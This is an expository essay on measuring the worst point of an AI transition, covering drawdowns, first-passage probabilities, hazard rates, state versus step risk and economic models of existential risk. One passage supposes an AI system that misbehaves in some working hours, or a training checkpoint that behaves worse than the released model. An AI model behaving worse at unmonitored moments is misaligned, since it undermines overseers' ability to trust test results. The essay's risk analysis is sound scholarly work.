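# Forecasting the Worst Point of an AI Transition

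## What the worst point is, and how it differs from the endpoint

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from assisting people to doing most cognitive work better than they can. Forecasts of it usually concern the endpoint, which is the state of the world, or of a particular system, at the end of the forecast period. Examples include whether people will be richer in 2040 and whether humanity will still exist. The worst point is the lowest level that anything people care about reaches along the way, or the moment when the risk of catastrophe is highest. Most of the vocabulary for it comes from investors, physicists and medical statisticians, who have long had to describe paths as well as endpoints.

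Suppose an index of human welfare stands at 100 today and could follow one of two paths. It could fall to 60 before rising to 120, or dip to 95 before rising to the same 120. A forecast of only the endpoint would be 120 for both paths, even though the index loses 40 points at the worst point of the first and 5 at the worst point of the second.

*The Mismeasurement of Risk* (2002), an article in the Financial Analysts Journal, makes much the same criticism of investors, who typically measure risk by their possible losses at the end of the investment period. It proposes two measures that cover the whole period, and these show substantially greater exposure to loss than investors normally assume. A dip that reverses can still matter because, as Goldberg and Mahmoud explain in *Drawdown* (2014), an investor who has borrowed money may have to sell at the bottom and miss the recovery. Similarly,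 the welfare index's final value of 120 is an average over the people alive at the end, so it excludes anyone who died when the index stood at 60.

### Measuring a path

Goldberg and Mahmoud define the drawdown at any moment as the highest level reached so far minus the present level. The maximum drawdown is the largest drawdown over the period. If an index climbs from 100 to 150 and then slides to 110, its drawdown is 40 points, or about 27 percent of the peak, even though it never goes below its starting value. A path can therefore look bad by its maximum drawdown but not by its lowest level. This difference could easily matter for AI, since a boom may come before the damage.

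The maximum drawdown also depends on the order of gains and losses. Starting from 100, two gains of 10 points and two losses of 10 lead back to 100 in any order. The maximum drawdown is 10 if they alternate, beginning with a gain, and 20 if both gains come first.

Measured drawdown also depends on how often the data are collected. Goldberg and Mahmoud note that an investor working with daily prices would not see the "flash crash", in which the stock market plunged and recovered within a day. Annual statistics on income or employment could miss a terrible quarter in the same way.

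Forecasters consider many possible paths and tend to report the average one, which can understate the worst point. Suppose that in half of all scenarios the index drops from 100 to 60 in 2028 and is back at 100 by 2031, while in the other half it holds at 100 until 2031 and then drops to 60. The average path never goes below 80, even though the index falls to 60 in every scenario. Goldberg and Mahmoud avoid this problem by first finding the maximum drawdown of each path and then looking at how those maxima are distributed. Their risk measure is the average maximum drawdown among the worst cases, for example the worst tenth.

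Often the question is whether a path will cross some line at all. Redner (2022), in *A First Look at First-Passage Processes*, defines the first-passage probability as the chance that a randomly moving quantity first reaches a given level at a specified time. *First-passage and escape problems in the Feller process* (2012) uses a cumulative version, the chance of reaching the level at that time or before, and this is the more useful one for forecasts. A small example shows how it differs from an endpoint probability. An index starts at 100 and each year rises or falls by 10 with even odds, for two years. There are four equally likely paths:

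| First year | Second year | At 90 or below at some time? | At 90 or below at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 120 | No | No |
| 110 | 100 | No | No |
| 90 | 100 | Yes | No |
| 90 | 80 | Yes | Yes |

The first-passage probability for a threshold of 90 is 50 percent. The chance of being at or below 90 at the end is 25 percent. The whole gap comes from the path that falls and recovers. (Longer and less tidy paths need proper formulas, but the logic is the same.)

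The hazard rate is the natural measure for catastrophes that strike all at once. It is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains it for cancer research, where the event might be death or relapse. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of getting through the period unharmed is e^(−H), a formula that *The mortality of companies* applies to the survival of firms, so the chance of the event is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the event can happen in a later month only if it has not happened already. For the same reason, H is not a probability and can exceed 1. Clark and colleagues suggest reading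 it as the expected number of events per person if the event could happen repeatedly.

### Four different claims

The claim that the AI transition will get worse before it gets better could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

The claim may be that the hazard rate peaks at some date and then declines. Medicine has many examples. Clark and colleagues followed 825 women with ovarian cancer. About a third died in the first year, and 29 percent were alive after five years. With a constant hazard and the same five-year survival, only about 22 percent would have died in the first year, so the danger was concentrated early. The hazard can also rise over time, as in their example of leukaemia, or rise and then fall, as in their example of tuberculosis.

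The hazard is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already, so it can peak in a different year from the one in which the catastrophe is most likely. If the hazard is 50 percent this year and 60 percent next year, the hazard is higher next year, but the catastrophe is more likely to happen this year. The chance that it happens next year is only 30 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that it has already happened by then. A peak in the hazard also doesn't mean that a catastrophe will happen at the peak, or ever.

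A speaker might instead mean that a recoverable loss along the way will be deeper than any loss that remains at the end. The claim is then about the level of something, such as income, employment or lives, and the welfare path that falls to 60 is a pure example. The weak form of the claim, that the lowest point is no higher than the endpoint, is true of every path. A stronger claim needs evidence of how far the path will fall below its endpoint and how long it will stay there.

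A further claim, about the whole range of possible paths, is that a threshold is more likely to be crossed at some time than to remain crossed at the end. This is also true almost by definition, because every path that ends below a threshold has crossed it or started below it, so again we need to estimate the size of the gap, here between the two probabilities. This claim differs from the claim about depth, because a path's worst point can be well below its endpoint without crossing the threshold. The welfare path that dips to 95, for example, adds nothing to the chance of crossing 90.

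The remaining claim is that an AI system behaves worse at some moment than it does on average or in its final version. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1 percent of its working hours. It might have a 1 percent chance of misbehaving in every hour, or it might reliably misbehave in one hour out of every hundred. The average is the same, but only in the second case is there a particular hour worth finding. Similarly, a checkpoint, a version of a model saved partway through training, might behave worse than the model developers eventually release. This becomes a worst point for the world only if someone is running the system at the bad moment, with enough access for the behaviour to do harm. Test results alone do not establish that these conditions hold.

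### Catastrophes with no way back

The distinction between the worst point and the endpoint disappears for absorbing states, which can't be left once entered. Extinction is the obvious example. In Redner's main example, an investor buys a share at $100 whose price moves up or down by $1 a day. The price can recover from $50, but at $0 the company is bankrupt and the investment is gone. The chance of reaching an absorbing state by some date is the same as the chance of being in it on that date, because humanity can't, for instance, go extinct in 2030 and recover by 2040.

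A "probability of doom" is a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Because extinction is permanent, the chance that it has happened by the end of a period equals the chance that it happens at any point during that period. An endpoint estimate therefore doesn't understate the risk of extinction along the way, provided that both figures cover the same period. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time, which is already a first-passage probability.

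A single probability of doom does not show how the risk is spread over time. A 10 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.105. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 0.09 percent a month. Concentrated in three months, it is 3.5 percent a month, a peak forty times as high with the same total. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, makes the general point that the timing of a burst of risk does not affect the chance of surviving to a later date, as long as the burst would be the same size whenever it came and the hazard afterwards does not depend on it.

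The timing of harm can matter a great deal to the people living through a transition. Clark and colleagues describe a lung cancer trial in which 81 percent of patients who had radiotherapy alone relapsed, against 69 percent of those who also had chemotherapy. They call these figures potentially misleading because they ignore how long patients spent in remission before relapsing. The median time without relapse was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both treatments. Knowing only the total harm also makes it hard to decide when to concentrate protective effort.

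The probability of ever crossing a threshold and the probability of being past it at the end differ only for losses that people can recover from, such as a deep recession, mass unemployment, or a war that stops short of ending civilization. They therefore also differ for "doom" if a forecaster's definition includes a collapse from which survivors could rebuild. It isn't always clear in advance which losses are recoverable because, as Sandberg notes, a population still recovering from one disaster is more vulnerable to smaller ones.

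### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition and builds up with the time spent there. A step risk comes from a particular move into a new condition, such as training a stronger AI model, and vanishes once the move is complete. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, says that Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction, but also notes a mention by Nick Beckstead in July 2013. Some authors, including Bostrom in later work, call step risk "transition risk." This term is easy to confuse with the AI transition, which is a whole period and can contain both kinds of risk.

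*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates state risk and step risk with a patient who has severe heart disease. The patient has a small risk of dying each day, and this state risk accumulates for as long as the disease goes untreated. Bypass surgery is a step risk, because it carries a much larger risk all at once. With invented numbers, a daily risk of 0.1 percent adds up to a 16 percent chance of death over 180 days. If the operation kills 5 percent of patients, operating twice as fast would not by itself halve that risk. A patient who waits the 180 days and then has the operation faces a total risk of about 21 percent.

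In Sandberg's terms, a state risk is an ongoing hazard and a step risk is an impulse, a spike so brief that it multiplies the chance of survival by some factor (0.95 for the operation). If the step also lowers the state risk afterwards, as successful surgery does, it is better to take it early, unless waiting would make the step itself safer. That exception matters a lot in arguments about AI, because safety research might make the step safer.

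McAleese classifies asteroid strikes and nuclear war as state risks, and the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, as a step risk. In this view, total risk climbs steeply around that event and then probably levels off, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the new system can prevent other catastrophes.

The picture of a single spike in risk depends on there being one event. In 2014, Bostrom called superintelligence a possible step risk on the condition that the takeoff is fast, and in 2026 he allows that there may be no specific moment of launch, only a continuous process of advances and deployments. In that case, the risk would have several peaks spread over time. Each stronger model would be a step, and between steps there would be state risk for as long as people run powerful systems that they cannot fully control. Moving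 through this period faster shortens exposure to the state risk but does little to reduce the step risks. Bostrom made this point in 2014 by noting that running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. Moving faster may well raise the step risks if it leaves less time to prepare.

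## The mathematics of crossing a threshold before the end

A path that starts above a threshold is at least as likely to cross it at some point as to end below it. How much more likely depends on how the path moves. The difference matters to investors because many financial arrangements depend on the worst day of a period, not the last. *The Mismeasurement of Risk*, by Mark Kritzman and Don Rich, gives several examples. A borrower may breach a loan agreement if assets fall below a set value at any time during the loan. A hedge fund with a large loss halfway through the year may face withdrawals that threaten its solvency, however good the second half would have been.

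### Loss at the end and loss along the way

One of Kritzman and Rich's two measures, the within-horizon probability of loss, is the first-passage probability for a loss of a given size. The other, continuous value at risk, is the loss that a portfolio has only a small chance (often 5 percent) of exceeding at any time in the period. Ordinary value at risk, which bank regulators have long used, is the loss that the portfolio has only that chance of exceeding on the final day. Boudoukh, Richardson and colleagues (2004) object in *MaxVaR* that it completely ignores the path before that day. Will Kinlaw of the research firm State Street Associates gives an invented example of the difference in an interview with FCLTGlobal, an organisation for long-term investors. A fund has a 5 percent chance of being more than $550 million down after five years, and a 5 percent chance of being more than $700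 million down at some point during those years.

Whether a precaution looks worthwhile can depend on whether risk is measured only at the end or throughout the period. Kritzman and Rich consider investors with foreign assets who can pay for protection against exchange-rate movements. Over a long horizon, this protection has little effect on the chance of a loss at the end, but it substantially reduces the chance of a loss along the way.

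The fund manager Rollins (2016) quotes estimates of the gap from Kritzman's firm, Windham Capital Management. An investor with a moderately cautious portfolio has about a 1 percent chance of being down by 10 percent or more after five years. The chance of being down by that much at some point during the five years is 15 percent, and it rises to 36 percent if the period is turbulent.

### Why the chance doubles when there is no drift

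The simplest model of such a path is Brownian motion, a continuous random path in which each movement is independent of earlier ones. Its drift, m, is the average change per year, and its volatility, s, is the standard deviation of the change over one year. Over T years the standard deviation is s√T rather than sT, because independent ups and downs partly cancel.

Suppose the drift is zero and the threshold is a distance b below the starting level. Each path that touches the threshold and ends above it can be paired with a mirrored path, which follows the same route until the first touch and then reverses every later movement. The mirrored path ends below the threshold, and it is just as likely as the original because up and down movements are equally likely. So exactly half of the paths that touch the threshold end below it. Since a path can't end below the threshold without touching it,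 the chance of touching is twice the chance of ending below. This argument is called the reflection principle. In the two-year table in the previous section, the path that falls to 90 and returns to 100 is the mirror image of the one that falls to 90 and then to 80.

diBartolomeo (2024), in *Managing Risks Over Short Horizons*, works with a portfolio of $1 million that has no expected return and a volatility of 10 percent a year. A loss of 30 percent is then three standard deviations, and the chance of ending the year with at least that loss is roughly one in 1,000. The chance of touching $700,000 during the year is double that. To bring it back to about one in 1,000, the investor would have to cut the portfolio's volatility from 10 to about 9 percent.

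A driftless path eventually crosses any threshold, however distant, but the chance that it is below the threshold at the end never exceeds 50 percent.

### Adding a drift

Most forecasts of AI, like most forecasts of share prices, include a trend. With a drift of m, the chance of touching the threshold at some time before T is

N((−b − mT)/(s√T)) + exp(−2mb/s²) · N((−b + mT)/(s√T)),

where N is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the number in brackets. The part before the plus sign is the chance of ending below the threshold. The rest is the chance of touching it and ending above. This again comes from reflection, but a path and its mirror image are no longer equally likely, because one moves with the drift and the other against it. The calculation therefore takes the chance that a path with the opposite drift would end below the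 threshold, and multiplies it by exp(−2mb/s²) to correct for the difference. With m = 0 the two parts are equal and the factor of two returns.

Suppose an index gains an average of 2 points a year, with a volatility of 10 points, and we want to know whether it will fall to 20 points below its starting value.

| Horizon | Chance of ending at least 20 points down | Chance of having been at least 20 points down at some time |
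|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4% | 3% |
| 10 years | 10% | 33% |
| 30 years | 7% | 42% |
| 100 years | 1.4% | 45% |

The chance of ending below the threshold is the same after one year as after a hundred, but the chance of having crossed it at some point is about fifteen times as high after a hundred years. The endpoint risk rises at first because the path needs time to fall 20 points from its start. It peaks at b/m years, here ten, and then falls as the trend carries the average path further above the threshold. The chance of having crossed can only rise with time, and it levels off at the chance of ever crossing, exp(−2mb/s²), or 45 percent. After a hundred years, only about 3 percent of the paths that have crossed the threshold are still below it, so a survey of final outcomes would miss the other 97 percent.

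Value at risk shows the same gap. This index has a 5 percent chance of being more than 32 points down at the end of ten years, and a 5 percent chance of being more than about 46 points down at some time during those years.

The within-horizon probability rises with the length of the horizon, so Kritzman and Rich challenge the common belief among investors that time reduces risk, which the middle column seems to support from year ten onwards. Sui (2024), in *What Is the Right Risk Measure for Long Term Investors?*, finds a similar conflict in simulations of a mixed portfolio over 20 years. The chance of being below the starting value was 0.8 percent after 15 years and 0.1 percent after 20, but the chance of a loss within any single year never dropped below about 26 percent. Sui regards all of these measures as correct and thinks that which one to use depends on how the investor experiences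 risk. That is reasonable for a pension fund that can wait out a bad decade, but less comforting for a society, whose members have to live through it.

### Falls from a peak

A drawdown is measured from the highest level so far, so the line that counts as "20 points down" rises with every new record, unlike a fixed threshold. The index in the table has a 45 percent chance of ever falling 20 points below its start, but if it runs for long enough, it is certain to fall 20 points below some earlier peak, because each new peak gives it another chance to do so. *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes* (2014) studies when this first happens and how often it happens again. The average wait for a first drawdown of size a is (s²/2m²)·(e^x − 1 − x), where x = 2ma/s². For 20 points on our index, that is a little over five years.

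Published figures don't always make clear whether they count falls below the starting value or falls from an earlier peak. Rollins reports a simulation by his own firm, 361 Capital, of 1,000 five-year paths for a portfolio of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds, built by resampling daily returns from 1994 to 2016. It gave a roughly 4 percent chance of being down by 9.8 percent or more at the end, and a roughly 95 percent chance of such a loss at some point during the five years. Windham's figure for a similar loss was 15 percent. A drift of 6.5 percent and a volatility of 11 percent a year reproduce the 4 percent, but with these numbers the formula gives only about a 33 percent chance of falling that far below the starting value at any point. So the 95 percent almost certainly counts falls from an earlier peak. With the same numbers, the average wait for one of those is 14 months, so few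 five-year paths would avoid it.

For a path without drift, the lowest point is on average about 0.8·s√T below the start, and the expected maximum drawdown is larger, about 1.25·s√T. The first figure follows from the reflection principle. Almost Sure's *The Brownian Drawdown Process* (2023) notes that, by this principle, the path's greatest height above its start has the same distribution as the distance between its start and end points. By symmetry, so does its greatest depth below the start. The second figure can be derived from a theorem by Paul Lévy. *Results on the Supremum of Fractional Brownian Motion* (2009) explains that the theorem implies that the maximum drawdown has the same distribution as the greatest distance the path reaches from its start in either direction. *On the Maximum Drawdown of a Brownian Motion*, by Magdon-Ismail, Atiya and colleagues (2004), gives an exact expression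 for the average. With a volatility of 10 points, the expected maximum drawdown is 12.5 points after one year and 25 after four, although the expected change in the index is zero.

With an upward drift, the expected maximum drawdown still grows, but more slowly. Over long horizons it rises with the logarithm of time, according to a formula in *Limiting Distribution of Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion*. For the index with a drift of 2, making the horizon ten times longer eventually adds about 58 points.

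A drawdown has a duration as well as a depth. Mahmoud (2016), in *The Temporal Dimension of Risk*, defines duration as the time the path takes to regain its previous peak, and notes that researchers have studied it much less than the size of the loss. A household with three months of savings can get through a 20-point fall in income that lasts a month, but perhaps not a 10-point fall that lasts three years. Mahmoud also finds that duration is highly sensitive to serial correlation, the tendency of one bad month to follow another, which the usual measures largely miss. If two paths have equally volatile months, the one whose bad months cluster together will spend longer below its old peak.

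Long spells below the starting value are common even in ordinary markets. *Within-horizon exposure to loss for dollar cost averaging and lump sum investing* (2005) estimates that someone who invests a lump sum in shares for five years has a more than 90 percent chance of being at a loss at some point, and should expect to spend about a year and a half at a loss. Investing the money in instalments cuts these figures to less than 50 percent and four months.

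### Why yearly forecasts obscure the worst point

Forecasters often publish a median and a range for each year. Suppose they are certain that a crisis will lower an index by 30 points in one of the next ten years, after which the index will recover fully, and they consider all ten years equally likely. Each year has a 90 percent chance of no crisis, so the median loss and even the 90th percentile are zero, while the mean loss is 3 points. A chart of the median and 90th percentile would show no loss in any year, although every possible path includes a 30-point loss.

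Wider ranges don't solve the problem. The 95th percentile is 30 in every year, so someone who read that line as a possible path would expect a decade of uninterrupted crisis, which cannot happen here either. The difficulty is that the yearly figures contain no information about how the years are connected. Three quite different sets of beliefs produce exactly the same ones:

| What the forecaster believes | Median and mean loss in each year | Chance of losing 30 in at least one year |
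|---|---|---|
| One crisis is certain, in a single unknown year | 0 and 3 | 100% |
| Each year has its own independent 10 percent chance of a crisis | 0 and 3 | 65% |
| There is a 10 percent chance of a slump that lasts all ten years, and otherwise no crisis | 0 and 3 | 10% |

The worst point cannot be worked out from yearly forecasts alone, then, however accurate each of them is.

Summarizing simulations day by day can understate how high the peak will be. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll et al., 2020) describes an imaginary island, Transmithaca, whose scientists know everything about an approaching virus except when it will arrive. They simulate the outbreak with many starting dates and publish the median and percentiles for each day. The islanders prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infections, but in every simulation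 the peak is above 4,000. The daily summaries are too low because the curves, though otherwise identical, peak on different dates, so on any one day most of them are not at their peak.

Real forecasts had the same flaw. Juul and his co-authors, who had helped forecast the epidemic in Denmark, examined 500 curves of daily hospital admissions, simulated on the assumption that Danes stopped social distancing. In 67 percent of them, the peak was above the 75th percentile for its day. With milder assumptions, the shares were 54 and 38 percent. A hospital that built capacity to the 75th percentile would have been too small in most of the severe scenarios, though an administrator could easily have thought the chance of this was one in four.

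The remedy, which Goldberg and Mahmoud use for drawdowns, is to find the worst point of each simulated path before summarising the paths. Juul and colleagues suggest ranking entire curves by how central they are, or simply counting how many contain the event of interest. If half of the curves include at least 20 consecutive days with at least 300 new patients a day, the probability of such a period is 50 percent. This count covers both depth and duration. A forecaster of AI's effects could likewise count the simulated paths in which unemployment stays above 15 percent for at least two years, whenever those years fall.

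The simulation also needs a short enough time step. Sui notes that a 10 percent drawdown in annual figures corresponds in practice to about 20 percent in monthly figures, so a model of the AI transition with yearly steps could miss half the depth of a fall.

### How much carries over to AI

The probability of crossing a threshold at some point is at least the probability of ending beyond it. This holds for any index and any kind of movement, so it applies to an AI transition. The factor of two and the 45 percent, however, require a continuous path with independent movements and a known drift and volatility, and there is little reason to expect an AI transition to meet any of these conditions.

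A Brownian path has to pass through −19 to reach −20. A large cyberattack or a war could take an index from 0 to −40 in a day, leaving it 20 points below the threshold. If up and down movements are otherwise equally likely, fewer than half of the paths that cross in such jumps will recover by the end, so crossing is less than twice as likely as ending below. If there is a single drop with no recovery, the two probabilities are equal. Quick recoveries increase the probability of crossing relative to that of ending below. In the example of the certain crisis, a loss at some time is ten times as likely as a loss in the final year.

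*Intra-Horizon Expected Shortfall and Risk Structure in Models with Jumps* (Mathys, Farkas and Vasiljević, 2020) fitted models with jumps to American share prices and crude oil prices from 1995 to 2020. The within-horizon risk measures were higher than the endpoint measures even for extreme losses, and a few large clusters of jumps accounted for much of the risk. This would be hard to do for AI, because the events that matter most would have the fewest precedents. The size of the correction also depends heavily on the assumed process. diBartolomeo cites estimates of the factor by which an investor must divide volatility to make up for first-passage risk, ranging from 1.11 to 2.64. At the upper end, the investor in his example would have to cut volatility from 10 percent to less than 4 percent.

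Feedback breaks the assumption that each movement is independent of the last. David Turkington, Kinlaw's colleague, explains in the interview with FCLTGlobal that share prices tend to continue in the same direction in the short run and return towards their average in the long run. The first tendency makes long-term risk greater than the standard calculation implies, and the second makes it smaller. In a three-year model of a typical pension or sovereign wealth fund, Kinlaw says, the standard calculation would have understated the chance of falling behind a benchmark by 50 percent. AI could plausibly produce both kinds of feedback. Job losses might reduce spending and cause more job losses, which would leave more paths below the threshold at the end. Or an early disaster might frighten governments into effective precautions, and then many paths would cross the threshold and come back. We can't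 tell from the mathematics which kind of feedback will dominate.

Even if the movements were Brownian, we would not know the drift. Someone who observed our index for 25 years and knew its volatility exactly would estimate its drift with a standard error of 2 points a year, which is as large as the drift itself. The chance of ever falling 20 points below the start would be 20 percent if the true drift were 4 points a year, and 100 percent if it were 0. Stock markets have a century or more of prices from which to estimate drift, but an AI transition has no comparable record.

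There is also no agreed index. Income, employment, lives and human control over AI systems could each reach a low point at a different time, and averaging them would make the worst point look milder than the separate falls. Mathys and colleagues rely on the more general fact that the lowest point of two combined investments is never lower than the sum of their separate lowest points. If one group's income drops by 40 points in 2029 and recovers before another group of the same size has its own 40-point drop in 2032, average income never falls by more than 20 points. The choice of index therefore partly determines how bad the worst point looks.

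Finally, an AI transition happens only once, so we can't check a 33 percent forecast against many outcomes, as a fund manager can with many funds over many periods. A bad period will also be hard to interpret while it is happening. Kinlaw describes an investor who is 20 percent down after ten years of a thirty-year plan and can't tell whether the plan is broken or always allowed for such a loss. On our index, with its upward drift of 2, about 10 percent of paths are at least 20 points down after ten years, compared with about 26 percent if there is no drift. A society in that position would have only weak evidence that the optimists were wrong about the trend.

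## Economic models of risk that rises and then falls

Extinction is permanent, so the worst point of a path that may end in it is the moment when the hazard rate is highest. Several well-known writers believe that humanity is now near that moment. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations may gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and he called this interval the "time of perils." The philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have expressed similar views. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a comparably permanent loss) by 2100 at one in six, an average hazard of a little over 0.2 percent a year. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) defines the time of perils hypothesis as the view that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives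 them.

### The area under the hazard curve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the hypothesis a mathematical form. They call the path of the hazard rate over time the hazard curve. The area under it up to any date is the cumulative hazard H, which again gives a survival chance of e^(−H). For humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely, the whole area has to be finite. No constant hazard meets this condition. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 37 percent, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. (The model covers only dangers that people create. The authors cite an estimate that natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, add less than 1 in 870,000 a year.)

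A falling hazard may not be enough either. If the hazard is 1 percent in the first year, half that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the area under the hazard curve is infinite. If it falls to a quarter of its first-year level in the second year, a ninth in the third and so on, the area is finite. Even in the infinite case, the chance of catastrophe would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach 50 percent. Whether the area is finite matters a great deal for an endless future, but it has almost no bearing on how dangerous the next fifty years will be.

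### Counting by technology instead of by year

Suppose the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. We can then find the area by going through the technology levels instead of the years. Each level contributes the hazard at that level multiplied by the time spent there. In symbols,

∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where A is the technology level, δ(A) is the hazard at that level, and Ȧ is the speed of progress in levels per year. Moving twice as fast through a dangerous stretch halves what that stretch adds to the total, and the rest of the curve keeps its shape. Faster progress therefore lowers the total risk, or makes no difference if a catastrophe was certain anyway.

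People living through the acceleration might easily believe, wrongly, that it raises total risk, because they would see the hazard climb sooner. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a possible "illusion of risky growth." *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes acceleration as accepting more danger in each year in return for fewer dangerous years.

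Stopping progress would keep the hazard at its present level forever, which makes a catastrophe certain eventually. Going back to 1924 would not help either, even though the hazard may have been much lower then, because the world would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

### Lowering the peak and lowering the total

Suppose the hazard will be 0.5 percent a year for twenty years, 2 percent for the next twenty, 0.5 percent for another twenty, and zero after that. The cumulative hazard is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45 percent. The table shows what happens if the world passes through the same stages at half or double the speed.

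| How the hazard responds to speed | Half speed | Normal speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (pure state risk) | 70%, peak 2% a year | 45%, peak 2% | 26%, peak 2% |
| In proportion (pure step risk) | 45%, peak 1% | 45%, peak 2% | 45%, peak 4% |
| With the square of speed | 26%, peak 0.5% | 45%, peak 2% | 70%, peak 8% |

If the hazard is proportional to speed raised to the power z, the cumulative hazard is proportional to speed to the power z − 1, because a faster journey takes less time. The rows of the table correspond to z = 0, 1 and 2.

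Lowering the peak and lowering the total are therefore different goals. With pure state risk, a government that slowed progress to reduce the danger in the worst year would leave that year's risk unchanged and raise the total from 45 to 70 percent. With pure step risk, the same policy would halve the peak without changing the total. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this accounting month by month to an AI takeoff.

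The case against stopping depends on how far ahead we look. One participant in the EA Forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* pointed out that humanity may be at the start of a very large rise in risk, in which case stagnation could be better than continuing. Suppose the risk in our example is pure state risk and the world stops in the first stage, where the hazard is 0.5 percent a year. After sixty years the chance of a catastrophe is 26 percent, compared with 45 percent for continuing through the peak. Stopping becomes the riskier choice after 120 years. If the middle stage had a hazard of 20 percent a year instead of 2, stopping would remain safer for 840 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not dispute this, and they note in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

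### When faster progress raises the total

The last row of the table shows one way speed can increase total risk. If step risk is convex in speed, so that doubling the speed more than doubles the hazard per year but only halves the number of years, total risk rises. This would happen if, for example, running two dangerous experiments at the same time were riskier than running them one after the other, perhaps because nobody had time to learn from the first.

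Real progress probably involves both state and step risk. Suppose half of the cumulative hazard in our example at normal speed is state risk, and the other half is step risk whose hazard rate grows with the square of speed. The chance of a catastrophe is then 45 percent at normal speed and 53 percent at either half or double speed, so normal speed is the safest. If state risk made up only a twentieth of the cumulative hazard at normal speed, the safest speed would be less than a quarter of normal.

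The December 2025 version of the paper, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, gives more attention to this safest speed. Its abstract describes the growth rate with the lowest risk as "typically positive" and says it "may easily be high," whereas the 2024 version concluded that acceleration typically lowers total risk unless policy fails badly enough or acceleration itself adds danger. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, convex step risk can make the safest rate finite, but any state risk keeps it above zero. This result doesn't justify 2PM's conclusion that it is an argument against slowing down, because a safest speed above zero could still be well below the present one.

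Faster technological progress can also raise the total risk if safety tools do not arrive sooner too. Suppose all the risk in our example is state risk, and the middle stage has a hazard of 2 percent only because a safety tool that arrives in year 20 cuts it from 6 percent. If technology moves twice as fast but the tool still arrives in year 20, the whole middle stage passes without it. The chance of a catastrophe rises from 45 to 50 percent, and the peak hazard triples.

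Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme case. Technology raises the hazard as it grows, while an independent set of safety policies reduces it by a factor of (1 + t)², where t is the time in years. The chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent if technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, but zero if it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5.

These exceptions matter for AI because the main result is about speeding up all technologies together. It applies to speeding up AI alone only if AI brings forward the defences against its own dangers by as much as it does the dangers.

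### Why richer societies might buy more safety

So far we have simply assumed that the hazard falls after its peak. Economists have a possible explanation for the fall, borrowed from environmental policy. In the pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve, pollution tends to rise while a country industrializes and may fall once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about a little extra income. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019), a first draft of the later paper, proposed an "existential risk Kuznets curve" with the same shape.

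In the 2024 model, a planner decides each year what share x of potential consumption people enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but risky technologies. The hazard rate is a constant times A^α·x^β, where A is the level of technology. Because α is positive, new technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. But β is larger than α, so society can reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety.

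At first, people are poor enough that the planner gives up nothing for safety, so the hazard grows with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so the planner eventually starts giving up consumption for safety by cutting x. The hazard then falls, but humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, is above 1. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and when γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. The authors use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from the economic literature.

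Their simulation starts in 1949 and has a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year today. By their formula, the hazard peaks at about 0.18 percent a year about 25 years from now. From today onward, the chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent. Most of the 35 percent chance of catastrophe comes after the peak, because the years before it contribute less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative hazard and the hazard eventually takes about 170 years to halve. The risk is therefore low in any one year and spread over centuries, rather than concentrated in a few years around the arrival of superintelligence. They chose some of the numbers to make the illustration clear, so the simulation is not a forecast of whether the risk will be spread out or concentrated.

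The simulation also shows that peak risk and total risk can move in opposite directions. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would immediately raise the hazard by 22 percent, but it would also raise the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten years of risk.

When step risk is convex, good policy can even make acceleration the safer choice. Once the planner has begun to cut x, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as z is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). That limit is 5 with the simulation's values, whereas it is 1 without policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula overemphasizes this effect because, under it, one safety measure covers any number of simultaneous experiments. That may be true of testing sewage for new pathogens, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

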